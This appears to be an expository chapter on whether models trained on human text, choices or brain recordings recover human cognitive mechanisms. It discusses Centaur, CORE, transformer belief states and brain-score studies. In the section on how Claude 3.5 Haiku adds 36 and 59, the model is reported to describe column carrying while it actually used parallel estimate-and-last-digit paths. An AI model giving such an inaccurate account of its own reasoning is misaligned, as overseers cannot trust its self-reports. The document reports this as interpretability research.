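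In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind almost all language models, on sequences from machines like this. One machine had three hidden states, and an observer could never be certain which one it was in. Each belief state about it consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can plot it as a point in a triangle. The points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found a linear map from the network's inner activity to these points that closely reproduced the fractal, although the network had received only the sequences, not the hidden states. For another machine, some belief states gave the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. The network's activity distinguished these too, so it contained more information than predicting the next symbol required.

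This is good evidence that a predictor can form an accurate picture of a hidden process, but the picture is different from the process. The coin-tossing machine is always in exactly one of three states, while a predictor needs further states, such as the one for "half and half", that the machine never enters. The same is true of a person. Suppose the woman drops one carry in fifty when she is rested and one in five when she is tired, and a reader at first thinks both conditions equally likely. After seeing her drop a carry in a single attempt, the reader should give tiredness a probability of 10/11, which matches no inner state of the woman, and put the chance that she drops the next carry at about 18%.

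A predictor's states also depend more on the pattern in the outputs than on the kind of thing that produced them. In 2025 Paul Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Shai trained networks on sequences that no machine with a finite number of ordinary hidden states could generate. Some of these sequences have a compact description in the mathematics of quantum theory. The networks learned to represent beliefs in the compact form, even though they ran on ordinary computers.

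A network's architecture affects how it arrives at its belief states. An ideal observer would update her probabilities after each symbol, but a transformer can process many earlier symbols at once. Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues reported in 2025 that transformers carry out a parallel and partly constrained version of the ideal calculation. Kulveit had this sort of effect in mind. But all these experiments used simple artificial sources, and nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary human text well enough to make the same comparison.

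### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In a 2025 experiment, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets around stars, calculated from Newton's law of gravitation. The transformer predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers then trained it further, on a small number of examples, to predict the force acting on a planet. If it had used Newton's law to predict the orbits, it should have learnt this easily. But its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them made no physical sense and changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

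Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, take this as an example of a model that fails to recover a simple process present in its training data. They compare such models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well using circles upon circles that don't exist. The experiment shows that a model can predict almost perfectly without learning the true law. But the network may have learned some other real structure. A single planet orbits a fixed star in an ellipse, so a model could predict its path by fitting an ellipse to the path so far, without calculating any forces. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

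Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They took networks that had learnt to predict moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board tended to allow the same next moves as the real one. This is compatible with Nanda's finding that such a network's activity encodes each square, because a network can contain information about the board and still, when it learns a new task, rely mainly on the distinctions that mattered for predicting the next move.

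### The same picture from two networks

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) found a sharper case, in which two networks produce practically the same outputs but work very differently inside. Each network draws a single picture by taking the coordinates of a point and giving the colour there. The researchers took three networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, from Picbreeder. On that website, visitors picked images they liked, and a program bred new variants from the networks behind them over many generations. For each of the three, the researchers trained another network with the same architecture to reproduce the picture, using the usual method of small adjustments that reduce error.

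They then varied one connection at a time to see how the picture changed. In the skull network bred by Picbreeder's visitors, one connection opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink, while the rest of the skull stayed recognisable. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that corresponded to no part of a face. The bred network used the skull's symmetry, whereas the trained one in effect drew the left and right sides separately. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it handles related features separately, and entangled, because it mixes features that should be independent.

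The two networks agree at practically every point of the picture, so they come close to grade 2 without grade 3. Koepke and colleagues cite the work as evidence that systems can agree in function when their inner representations do not match. The networks' different histories seem to explain why their representations differ. This fits Serre and Pavlick's point that brains evolved and developed under constraints that do not apply to large models.

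Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same defect, but their main evidence comes from tiny networks that each memorised one picture. Memorising one picture is a very easy task in Cao and Yamins's sense, so we should expect many solutions. A model that has to predict billions of sentences benefits much more from using one component for many purposes. The experiment refutes the claim that matching outputs always require matching structure, but it doesn't show how often large models match people's outputs with a disordered structure of this kind.

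### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the sum in our example. They built a substitute for parts of the model from components that are easier to interpret, called features, and traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They then tested the result by altering the corresponding activity in the real model.

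The model added 36 and 59 along two main paths at once:

- On one path, features that respond to the approximate size of the numbers led to a rough estimate of the sum, somewhere around 92.
- On the other, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 led to a sum ending in 5, as if the model had looked it up in a table.

The two results together are enough to determine the sum. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the rough path narrows the sum to the range from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95. In this account, the model never carries a 1 from the ones to the tens. Yet when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They suggested that it had learnt to explain sums from people's written explanations, and had learnt to do them separately.

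The model's limits help to explain why its method differs from the human procedure. The woman works with a few digits at a time and can take as many steps as she needs. The model has to produce each token in a fixed number of layers, though it can do many computations in parallel in each layer. If it answers directly, it has to produce the 9 before the 5 or at the same time, whereas column addition finds the 5 first.

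The two procedures should also produce different errors. When the woman forgets to carry, her answer is 10 too low, which happens only in sums that need a carry. If the model gets the last digit right but its rough estimate is too far off, its answer could be 10 too low or 10 too high, even for a sum like 31 + 42 that needs no carry. Both might write 85 for 36 + 59, so an observer would need to see their mistakes on many sums to tell them apart. To predict the woman's slips well, a model would have to represent whether a sum needs a carry, even if it didn't use carrying to find the right answer itself.

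This evidence has limits too. Lindsey and colleagues said their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been trained further after the prediction stage, so it isn't a pure predictor of human text. But other models appear to add in a related way. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three openly available models represent numbers partly as positions on circles. Positions on one circle repeat every ten numbers, which keeps track of the last digit. The models seem more like one another than like a child who has learnt to carry, as we would expect from the contravariance principle.

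Dehaene and Cohen's two patients offer a loose human parallel. Their injuries suggested a similar division between judging quantities and recalling arithmetic facts, but don't show that people combine the two abilities to add the way the model does.

### A workspace in language models

A model may resemble a person in its overall organisation, whatever steps it takes. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and Dehaene later developed, many specialised processes run in the brain in parallel without our being aware of them. A few contents at a time enter a shared workspace, where all the other processes can use them. Once a person consciously sees the 36, she can say it aloud, remember it or add something to it. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in language models.

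How much this shows about likeness to human minds depends on which features of a workspace the models have. Wide availability alone would not be surprising, because each layer of a standard transformer adds its results to a common list of numbers that later layers can read. It would be more informative if only a few contents could occupy the structure at once, if they competed for a place in it, and if removing one of them affected many abilities. Functionalists could count that as a real similarity in organisation, at a coarse level of grade 3.

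Even then, the workspace might contain 36, 59 and 95 but never a carried 1. The woman and her neighbour presumably both have a global workspace, but they add differently. The theory is also a disputed account of which contents are conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology, as Seth suggests it may, could accept that a model has such a structure and still deny that it experiences anything.

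### Shared distinctions and different steps

A predictor of human text is most likely to share with people the distinctions that affect what they write next. Whatever its design, it will predict badly if nothing in it separates nouns from verbs or cars from boats. Serre and Pavlick report that researchers generally accept that language models represent parts of speech and the grammatical relations between words, and that these representations influence what the models produce. The broad categories that vision and language models share are probably also distinctions of this kind. So is a predictor's estimate of whether a writer is tired, although the writer's tiredness is itself a condition of her body.

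There is much less reason to expect the same steps, because steps depend on memory, time and how much a system can do in parallel. Rothschild recommends comparing people and AI systems by the problems they learn to solve and the general form of their learning, so the comparison doesn't depend on how either is built. These comparisons are easier to defend, but they can't show whether a model carries a 1 when it adds.

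A model can share more of a person's steps when it writes them down, as reasoning models do before they answer. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1" before adding the tens, it can use the carried 1 in its text, just as the woman can use a 1 written above her tens column. Researchers could test whether the model uses it by changing the carried 1 to a 0 and seeing whether the answer becomes 85. If it does, the model and the woman follow the same procedure from one written step to the next, even if the model finds 6 + 9 in a way that no person would.

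## What models trained on human choices have recovered

A psychological experiment records what a person saw and what she did next, whereas ordinary text seldom records the circumstances in which someone wrote it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used records of such experiments to train Centaur, a model meant to predict human behaviour in any experiment that someone can describe in words. They built it by further training Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices.

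Each transcript in Psych-101 covers one person's session. It gives the instructions and then lists, trial by trial, what the participant saw, which button she pressed and what happened as a result. To make Centaur, the researchers left Llama's parameters unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained these only to predict the participants' responses, not the rest of the transcript.

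### How well Centaur predicts people

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with plain Llama and with 14 psychological and statistical models, each designed for a particular kind of task. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average error per response (lower is better), measured as −log p, which developers also use for language models.

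| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A model that always gave the actual response a probability of 64% would have an average error of 0.44, and one that always gave it 57% would have an average error of 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The comparison favours Centaur in one respect, because the researchers fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur receives a person's earlier choices and can adapt to her habits.

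A participant's earlier choices also make the next one easier to predict. If someone has pressed the left button ten times in a row, a model can do well by predicting an eleventh. Musslick (2025) therefore points out that a model may be good at predicting a participant's next response but bad at generating a whole series of plausible responses. Binz and colleagues tested this by having Centaur continue from its own choices in three experiments.

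One of these was the two-step task. The player picks one of two rockets. Each usually flies to its own planet, but 30% of the time it goes to the other one. She then picks one of two aliens on that planet, who may give her treasure. Suppose her rocket takes her to the unexpected planet and she finds treasure there. A player who repeats what worked will take the same rocket again, while one who plans will switch, because the other rocket is more likely to return her to that planet. People's choices therefore carry some information about which method they use, as mistakes in addition do. Some participants plan, some repeat what worked, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated players showed a similar spread, so it had not just learnt to imitate an average person.

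The researchers also tested whether the models' inner activity could predict activity in each brain region, using fMRI scans of 94 people playing the two-step task. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's. In a second data set, from five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage was tiny (0.007 in the correlation) and not statistically significant at any single layer. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that a person's brain and Centaur must both reflect the structure of the task, so one would expect some correlation between them even if they handle the task differently.

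### Where Centaur stops behaving like a person

The cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack said in The New York Times' *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All* that Centaur does all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject". *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) disagrees, arguing that nothing in Centaur imposes the most basic limits of human cognition and that it behaves wildly implausibly in simple tests. In a test of short-term memory, it recalled 256 digits, where people typically manage about seven, according to a *Science* news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software. It Is Alive!* (2025). Its reaction times also differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

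Centaur can recall 256 digits because a transformer can look back at every token in its input, and the transcripts in Psych-101 run to about 32,000 tokens. The memory result shows that Centaur falls short of grade 2, which requires the same responses as people in all possible cases. Centaur closely matches people on the kinds of trial in its data, but not on tests that go far beyond them.

People tend to take longer to respond when they are less certain what to do. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur's uncertainty about a response predicted how long people took better than Llama's or the specialised models' uncertainty did. But Centaur itself, as Orr and colleagues point out, takes equally long over every response, and when it writes down a time in milliseconds, that number is only the next token it predicts.

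Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, altered the transcripts for four tasks by removing the instructions, removing everything except the choices, or putting in misleading instructions. Centaur's predictions got worse when instructions were missing or misleading, but they were still better than those of the specialised models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not really understand instructions, since a person could not do these tasks without them.

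This is a fair objection to calling Centaur a simulation of a participant, who would choose differently if told to, but it matters less for Centaur as a predictor. The people in the transcripts had followed the original instructions, as their earlier choices show. A reader who noticed that the replacement instructions didn't fit those choices would be right to ignore the replacements when predicting the next choice.

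### What the predictions depend on

Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu reported in 2025 that Centaur kept much of its accuracy in some experiments even when it received only a person's past choices. That raised the suspicion that it exploits habits in the sequence of button presses and pays little attention to the task. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this suspicion more widely. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from the transcripts step by step. They measured how much of its advantage over guessing a model kept:

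R = (ln k − error with altered transcript) / (ln k − error with original transcript)

Here k is the number of possible responses, and ln k is the error of a model that gives each of them the same probability. So R is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it does no better than guessing. Averaged over 27 experiments and eight models, the results were:

| What the transcript contained | R |
|---|---|
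| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" for what people saw and won | −0.12 |
| Only past choices and a list of the possible responses | −0.26 |

The models therefore relied mainly on what participants had seen and what had happened after each choice. Their use of trial order also fit the task. Shuffling the earlier trials made almost no difference when people judged unrelated sets of objects, but it mattered when each new offer depended on the previous answer.

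A model that had merely lost information could still score 0 by guessing. The models that scored below 0 must have been confidently wrong, presumably because they had never trained on transcripts full of placeholders. The experiment shows that these models normally use the content of the task, but it doesn't show how well a model could predict people if it had trained on past choices alone. Oh and Gobet also tested their own models rather than Centaur, although they trained them on the same data in much the same way.

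Model size made surprisingly little difference to how well the choices of new participants were predicted. Orr and colleagues had wondered whether 500 million parameters might be enough to predict the choices in Psych-101. With suitable training settings, one of Oh and Gobet's models, which had 600 million parameters, matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants. Larger models did better on 18 experiments that were new to them, taken from Psych-201, a newer collection 3.5 times the size of Psych-101. But only three of the fourteen trained models predicted these experiments better than the best language model that had not been trained on the choice data. Much of what the models learnt from human choices therefore seems to apply to particular kinds of experiment rather than to people in general.

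### Prediction and mechanism

Other critics object that even perfect predictions would not make Centaur a model of the mind. Orr and colleagues compare it with cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, which are programs that specify how memory, learning and decision-making work and interact. All of these architectures rule out some behaviour, such as memories becoming easier to retrieve the longer they are left, or better recall for longer lists. They think Centaur could learn to reproduce data showing these patterns as readily as real data. If so, its success tells us little about how people remember, and its failure would not refute any theory of memory.

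Binz and colleagues showed that Centaur predicts people better than it predicts an artificial agent. In a set of economic games, it correctly predicted 64% of human responses and 35% of the agent's. This shows that Centaur learned patterns in how people behave from its training. It does not refute the claim by Orr and colleagues that the same method would have worked on records of a creature with an entirely different mind.

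In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that Centaur's developers assume functionalism without defending it. Da Pelo and colleagues call the resulting mistake the ascription fallacy, which is to infer from a match between a machine's behaviour and ours that the same processes produce both. As they remark, the assumption is closer to behaviourism than to functionalism, since functionalists in philosophy also require the right inner states.

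They supported their argument with the two-step task. They gave five general language models information about how the task works, without training them on human choices, and report that these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. They had to estimate the models' probabilities by asking for each response 150 times, and they say the figures are not strictly comparable with Centaur's.

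Da Pelo and colleagues also listed four mechanisms that, according to the standard theory, people use in this task: adjusting their expectations after each reward, holding information in mind between the first choice and the reward, a memory limit of three or four items, and working out the value of a rocket from where it usually goes. They credited Centaur only with holding information. The missing memory limit is a clear difference from people, but the other two judgements are less secure. Da Pelo and colleagues reason that Centaur can't learn during the task because its parameters stay fixed, yet a network's activity can change with every new trial even if its parameters do not. Researchers would have to examine that activity to find out whether it represents where the rockets usually go, as they did when they found the state of the board in networks trained on Othello.

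Centaur's developers are more modest about it than some of their critics suggest. They call for further work to turn it into a theory, and they show how this might be done. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated positively or not by four experts of varying reliability. The researchers gave the data to a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, which proposed a rule: choose the product with more positive ratings, and if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but a positive rating from a more reliable expert. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a mixture of two rules of thumb, counting the positive ratings and trusting the more reliable experts. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better,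 the strict rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the mixture 71.7.

A short formula that people can understand thus did as well as a model with 70 billion parameters. But we still can't tell from it what the participants were doing. Counting gives all four experts a weight of 1, while trusting the better experts gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An equal mixture of the two gives weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. Someone who used neither rule and just added up the ratings with these weights would make the same choices. Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine rules of thumb instead of weighing up all the ratings. Their result is evidence against the particular weights they had tested earlier (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6), but not against weighing in general.

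### CORE

In October 2026 two of Centaur's developers, Binz and Schulz, published a preprint on a very different model, CORE (*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*). They now class Centaur among the "black-box engines" that predict behaviour without explaining it, which concedes a good part of what the critics had said. CORE consists almost entirely of memories that follow a few principles psychologists already accept.

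CORE receives a transcript as a series of speech sounds. At each step it files the current input in a memory under a key, a list of numbers that works like a label. It does this in four stages:

1. It lets the old contents of the memory fade a little.
2. It checks what the faded memory predicts for the current key.
3. It subtracts this prediction from the actual input to get the prediction error.
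4. It adds part of the error to the memory under that key.

In symbols, with H for the memory, x for the input and k for the key:

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁αₜ + βₜ(xₜ − Hₜ₋₁αₜkₜ)kₜᵀ

The forgetting factor α determines how much of the memory's old contents remains, and the learning rate β determines how much of the error is added to it. CORE calculates both from each input, so its rate of forgetting can vary with context. To read the memory, it forms a query and retrieves what is stored under keys similar to that query.

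A simplified example with single numbers shows the effect. Suppose the memory holds an expectation of 40 points for a slot machine, and the forgetting factor is 0.9. The faded memory predicts 36 points. If the machine pays 60, the error is 24. With a learning rate of 0.25, CORE adds 6, and it now expects 42 points. (In the model itself, the entries are long lists of numbers that have no such simple meaning.)

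CORE has six layers, each with four of these memories. It has 452,608 parameters in total, about 150,000 times fewer than Centaur. Binz and Schulz trained it from scratch on 7,036,442 choices from 137 Psych-201 experiments in which people pressed buttons. They then compared its total error on 597,873 choices from other sessions with that of several alternatives. Dividing each total by the number of choices gives the same kind of average as reported for Centaur above.

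| Model | Total error | Average per choice |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 262,572 | 0.44 |
| CORE, storing whole inputs instead of errors | 266,995 | 0.45 |
| CORE, with word pieces instead of speech sounds | 269,586 | 0.45 |
| CORE, without forgetting | 276,055 | 0.46 |
| Transformer with as many layers | 329,043 | 0.55 |
| CORE, with one layer instead of six | 361,488 | 0.60 |
| Centaur | 389,151 | 0.65 |

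#### Whether the comparison with Centaur is fair

Binz and Schulz do not say that they retrained Centaur for this test. If they used the original version, the comparison was uneven. CORE had trained on other sessions of every experiment in the test, in the same format, while some of the experiments and the wording of the transcripts would have been new to Centaur. However, some experiments are in both collections, so Centaur may have trained on a few of the test sessions, which would help it. In its own test on familiar experiments, Centaur had an average error of 0.44, the same as CORE's here, although the two tests used different choices.

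Even the one-layer version of CORE beat Centaur, although Binz and Schulz say that a single layer is not expressive enough to capture human behaviour. This is a further reason for doubt, because it seems more likely that the test put Centaur at a disadvantage than that such a limited model predicts people better in general.

The comparison with the transformer is fairer, because Binz and Schulz trained both models on the same choices. The transformer received its text in word pieces, but CORE beat it comfortably even when CORE received word pieces too. This is good evidence that CORE's design suits these data, at least for small models without earlier training on text. But Binz and Schulz trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

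#### What the missing parts show

Every change to CORE made its predictions worse, so Binz and Schulz conclude that it relies on all its components. That holds for CORE, but another model may predict equally well without some of those components. Suppose we build a model of the woman's addition that carries. If we disable the carrying, its predictions will get worse. The same will happen if we build a model that rounds up and subtracts, then disable the subtraction. We can't determine from either result which procedure she uses. Centaur has no built-in forgetting and no memory into which it writes prediction errors, but it predicts the choices in Psych-101 very well.

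Some changes also mattered much more than others. Storing whole inputs instead of errors raised CORE's total error by less than 2%, and removing forgetting raised it by about 5%. Reducing six layers to one raised it by 38%, but it also removed most of the model's parameters. Binz and Schulz gave CORE several layers because of the idea that cognition works at several levels. This result supports that idea only weakly, since it may mainly show that a very small network can't learn 137 experiments.

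#### What the reproduced effects show

Binz and Schulz also ran CORE through simulated experiments, where it reproduced 50 of 67 effects that psychologists had found in people. This is a harder test than predicting the next button press, because CORE had to act on its own earlier choices, and psychologists had designed many of the experiments to distinguish between theories. CORE reproduced all 11 effects about how people explore unfamiliar options, but only 7 of 12 about language and social judgement, where people draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory. A version of CORE without forgetting reproduced 42 effects, and a version with one layer reproduced only 22.

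These results exclude many models that would pass a test of prediction alone. But effects are still behaviour, so the proofs that different mechanisms can behave alike apply to them too, and CORE provides an example. Psychologists treat a certain pattern of choices in the two-step task as the sign that a player is planning. CORE produced this pattern in two of three such experiments, although Binz and Schulz say it contains no explicit planning mechanism. Either it has learnt to plan using its memories or the pattern isn't a reliable sign of planning, and we can't determine which from the choices alone.

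CORE's inner workings can be partly interpreted, unlike Centaur's, because its designers know what each forgetting factor and learning rate does. They found that learning rates tended to fall during a game, as they should for a learner who is accumulating evidence. Memories also faded faster when one game ended and another began, which fits a theory that people divide experience into separate events. Averaged over experiments, 89 of the 128 learning rates in one layer and 94 of its 128 forgetting factors followed these patterns. Nobody had programmed the patterns in, so they are some evidence that CORE handles its tasks sensibly. However, psychologists inferred the same patterns in people largely from behaviour, and Binz and Schulz acknowledge that the way CORE computes its keys and learning rates has no basis in theory yet.

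### Telling the two models apart

Centaur and CORE predict many of the same choices by very different means. Centaur can use the entire transcript at any moment, along with what Llama learnt from an enormous quantity of text. CORE was trained only on the experiments and must store what it retains in memories of fixed size. At most one of them can closely resemble the participants at grade 3 (the same algorithm and representations), and we cannot tell from the difference between their scores which one does, if either.

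New experiments could test them more strictly. CORE's limited memory makes it a better candidate than Centaur for explaining why people forget long lists. But CORE can only respond with button presses, so in its present form it cannot take the test in which Centaur recalled 256 digits. When Binz and Schulz removed forgetting from CORE, the effects it no longer reproduced were mainly those that depend on the current trial or context, such as changes in how much risk people take. If psychologists could disturb forgetting in people and the same effects disappeared, that would be much stronger evidence for CORE than another good fit to data.

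The data also limit what any model can recover. Oh and Gobet point out that nobody appears in more than one experiment in either Psych-101 or Psych-201. A model can therefore learn how people in general play the two-step task and judge shapes, but the data cannot show whether the same mechanisms in one person do both.

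## What brain recordings and verbal reports add

People's choices alone don't show whether Centaur or CORE, if either, works as people do, but other data might help settle this. If thoughts are brain states, a brain recording is evidence about the thinking itself and not only its results, so it should rule out some mechanisms that fit the choices equally well. People can also say what they are thinking, which is much cheaper to record.

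### How researchers compare a language model with a brain

Researchers give a person and a language model the same text, then try to predict the person's brain activity from the model's. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients while they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They represented each word by a list of numbers, such as 50 numbers a₁ to a₅₀, and fitted a linear map for each electrode:

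predicted activity = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₀a₅₀

The weights w and the constant b are the same for every word. The researchers then tested the map on words they had not used to fit it. The result, often called a brain score, is either the correlation between predicted and actual activity or the share of the variation that the map predicts:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the map) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

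If always predicting the average gives a mean squared error of 4 and the map gives 3, R² is 0.25. Recordings are noisy, so researchers often divide the score by an estimate of the best score any model could reach.

A high score means the model's activity contains information about something that varies with the recorded brain activity, but it doesn't show what that something is. Suppose the woman who carries and her neighbour who rounds up do sums in a scanner, and a language model has one activation that is high when both numbers end in large digits. Both people may need to concentrate harder on such sums, she to carry and he to round and correct. That activation could then help predict activity in both brains, although the two people use different procedures and the model might use a third.

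### The early results

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models could predict three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a large version of OpenAI's GPT-2, did best. In one set, it predicted all the variation the researchers thought any model could. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better, which the researchers took as evidence that the brain also understands language by predicting it. Even untrained models with random parameters did surprisingly well, so the transformer design may itself be brain-like.

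Goldstein and colleagues looked for prediction more directly. They asked 50 other people to guess every word of the podcast from the words before it. On average 28% of the guesses were right, and how predictable a word was for people correlated at 0.79 with how predictable it was for GPT-2. In the patients, who were only listening, brain activity carried information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker said it. This effect remained when the researchers removed information about the previous word, which could have produced it because neighbouring words are related. They concluded that brains and language models both predict the next word, register surprise when the prediction is wrong, and represent words in context. But they also wrote that the internal mechanisms differ, so they claimed a likeness only at a coarse level of grade 3.

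A good match with a predictive model doesn't by itself show that the brain predicts. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* proposes another explanation, that training on prediction leads a model to learn features of language that are useful for many purposes. A brain could use the same features without learning them by prediction.

### Simpler explanations of the scores

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the three sets of recordings from 2021 and found that Schrimpf and colleagues had divided the data at random, so one sentence of a passage could be in the test data while its neighbours were in the training data. Brain activity drifts slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so a map can predict activity during a passage's third sentence fairly well just from activity during the second and fourth.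 Hadidi and colleagues built a model that represented only which samples were close together in time, with no information about language, and it scored about as well as GPT2-XL or better.

They then tested on whole passages, sentences or stories left out when fitting the maps. GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed well above that of the timing model, which dropped to zero. But simple features accounted for more than 80% of the variation that GPT2-XL still predicted in each set. These features were the position of a word or sentence in the text, the rate at which words arrived and, for one set, static word vectors, which represent a word with the same list of numbers in every context. Among models that take context into account, those that predicted the next word better no longer had reliably higher brain scores.

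The success of untrained models also had a mundane explanation. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that when researchers add up a network's activations over all the words in a sentence, longer sentences tend to give larger totals. Even a random network's totals therefore reflect sentence length. In the recordings they studied most closely, sentence length and position accounted for everything the untrained model could predict.

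These findings seriously weaken the 2021 study, but not every study like it. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one of them divided its data at random. Studies with longer stories also often find that better predictors score higher. Some effects of position may themselves reflect comprehension. In one of the three sets, activity at many electrodes rises as a sentence goes on, possibly because the listener or reader is putting its meaning together.

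Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted activity in much the same regions for all three languages, so the match is not specific to English. But prediction accuracy hardly changed from one layer of a model to the next, and representations of words in context did not consistently predict activity better than static ones. Accuracy also did not track how surprising the words were or how much each layer compressed its information. They concluded that prediction accuracy mostly reflects information about words that persists across layers, and that it reveals little about computation shared by models and brains.

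*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports a more specific likeness, that a model's deeper layers correspond to later responses in the brain. The two results can both be right, since Yang and colleagues used scans taken every two seconds, which can't separate the stages of a response to a single word. The match in timing is better evidence of similar processing than a high score alone. However, any system that builds complex features from simple ones has to compute the simple ones first, so many different procedures would show this order.

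*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most sceptical result. Jia required a model's activity to predict brain activity better than the best of several decoys, which included the same model activity shifted in time and random numbers that changed as slowly as the real ones. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a baseline of simple features, but none met the full standard. To check that the method could detect real structure, Jia tested it on two recordings of the same brain in one collection. It detected their likeness, but Jia ran only some of the tests on them. Only an artificial signal that Jia had planted passed all the tests. We therefore don't know whether one human brain would count as aligned with another by this standard, so the models' failure to meet it can't establish that they are unlike people.

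### From a good match to the same mechanism

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argued in 2023 that the usual reasoning from such scores is invalid however well researchers collect the data. In outline, the reasoning is:

1. If a model works as the brain does, its activity will correlate with the brain's.
2. Its activity correlates with the brain's.
3. So it works as the brain does.

A correlation between two systems does not show that they share a mechanism, because different mechanisms may have produced it. For example, the hands of a spring clock and a quartz clock correlate almost perfectly, even though the clocks work differently.

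Scientists can reply that they are not offering a deduction. Wet streets are some evidence of rain, and how strong the evidence is depends on how likely the streets were to be wet without it. For brain scores, the relevant ratio is

P(high score | same mechanism) / P(high score | different mechanism)

Suppose we start out thinking a shared mechanism is as likely as not. If the probability of a high score is 0.9 with a shared mechanism and 0.8 without one, a high score should raise our confidence in a shared mechanism only from 50% to 53%. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, our confidence should rise to 90%. Guest and Martin are right that the correlation doesn't entail a shared mechanism, and the reanalyses show that it is often weak evidence for one, because word position and static vectors can score nearly as high.

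People have also made the opposite mistake. When someone hears four words a second, and every four words form a sentence, brain activity shows rhythms of one, two and four cycles a second, as if the brain were tracking sentences, phrases and words. Stefan Frank and Jinbiao Yang showed that static word vectors can produce the same rhythms without representing sentences. *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* warns against concluding from this, as some readers did, that the brain doesn't represent sentences, because a mechanism that can produce the rhythms isn't necessarily the one the brain uses.

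### Training on brain recordings

Besides comparing a finished model with brain recordings, researchers can train a model on them, which gives it information that text doesn't contain. In 2019 Dan Schwartz, Mariya Toneva and Leila Wehbe further trained the language model BERT to predict the brain activity of people reading a story. Its predictions improved, including for people whose recordings it had not trained on, and its performance on ordinary language tasks stayed about the same.

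Later work with speech models found larger effects. Omer Moussa and Toneva reported in 2025 that training on several people's scans at once raised brain scores by up to 50% and cut the data needed from a new person to a fifth. The models also improved on tasks that involve meaning. Their earlier study with Dietrich Klakow included a control in which the scans no longer matched the speech, and it did not bring the same benefits. The training rewarded higher brain scores, so the improvement on other tasks is more interesting. But speech models start out with much less information about meaning than text models do, and scans of people who understand a story may just be an indirect way of supplying it.

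Training a model on text about the right subjects, without any brain recordings, can also improve its match to brains. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that GPT2-XL matched brains worst on social and emotional matters and on physical common sense. The model predicted brain responses better after further training on data about those themes.

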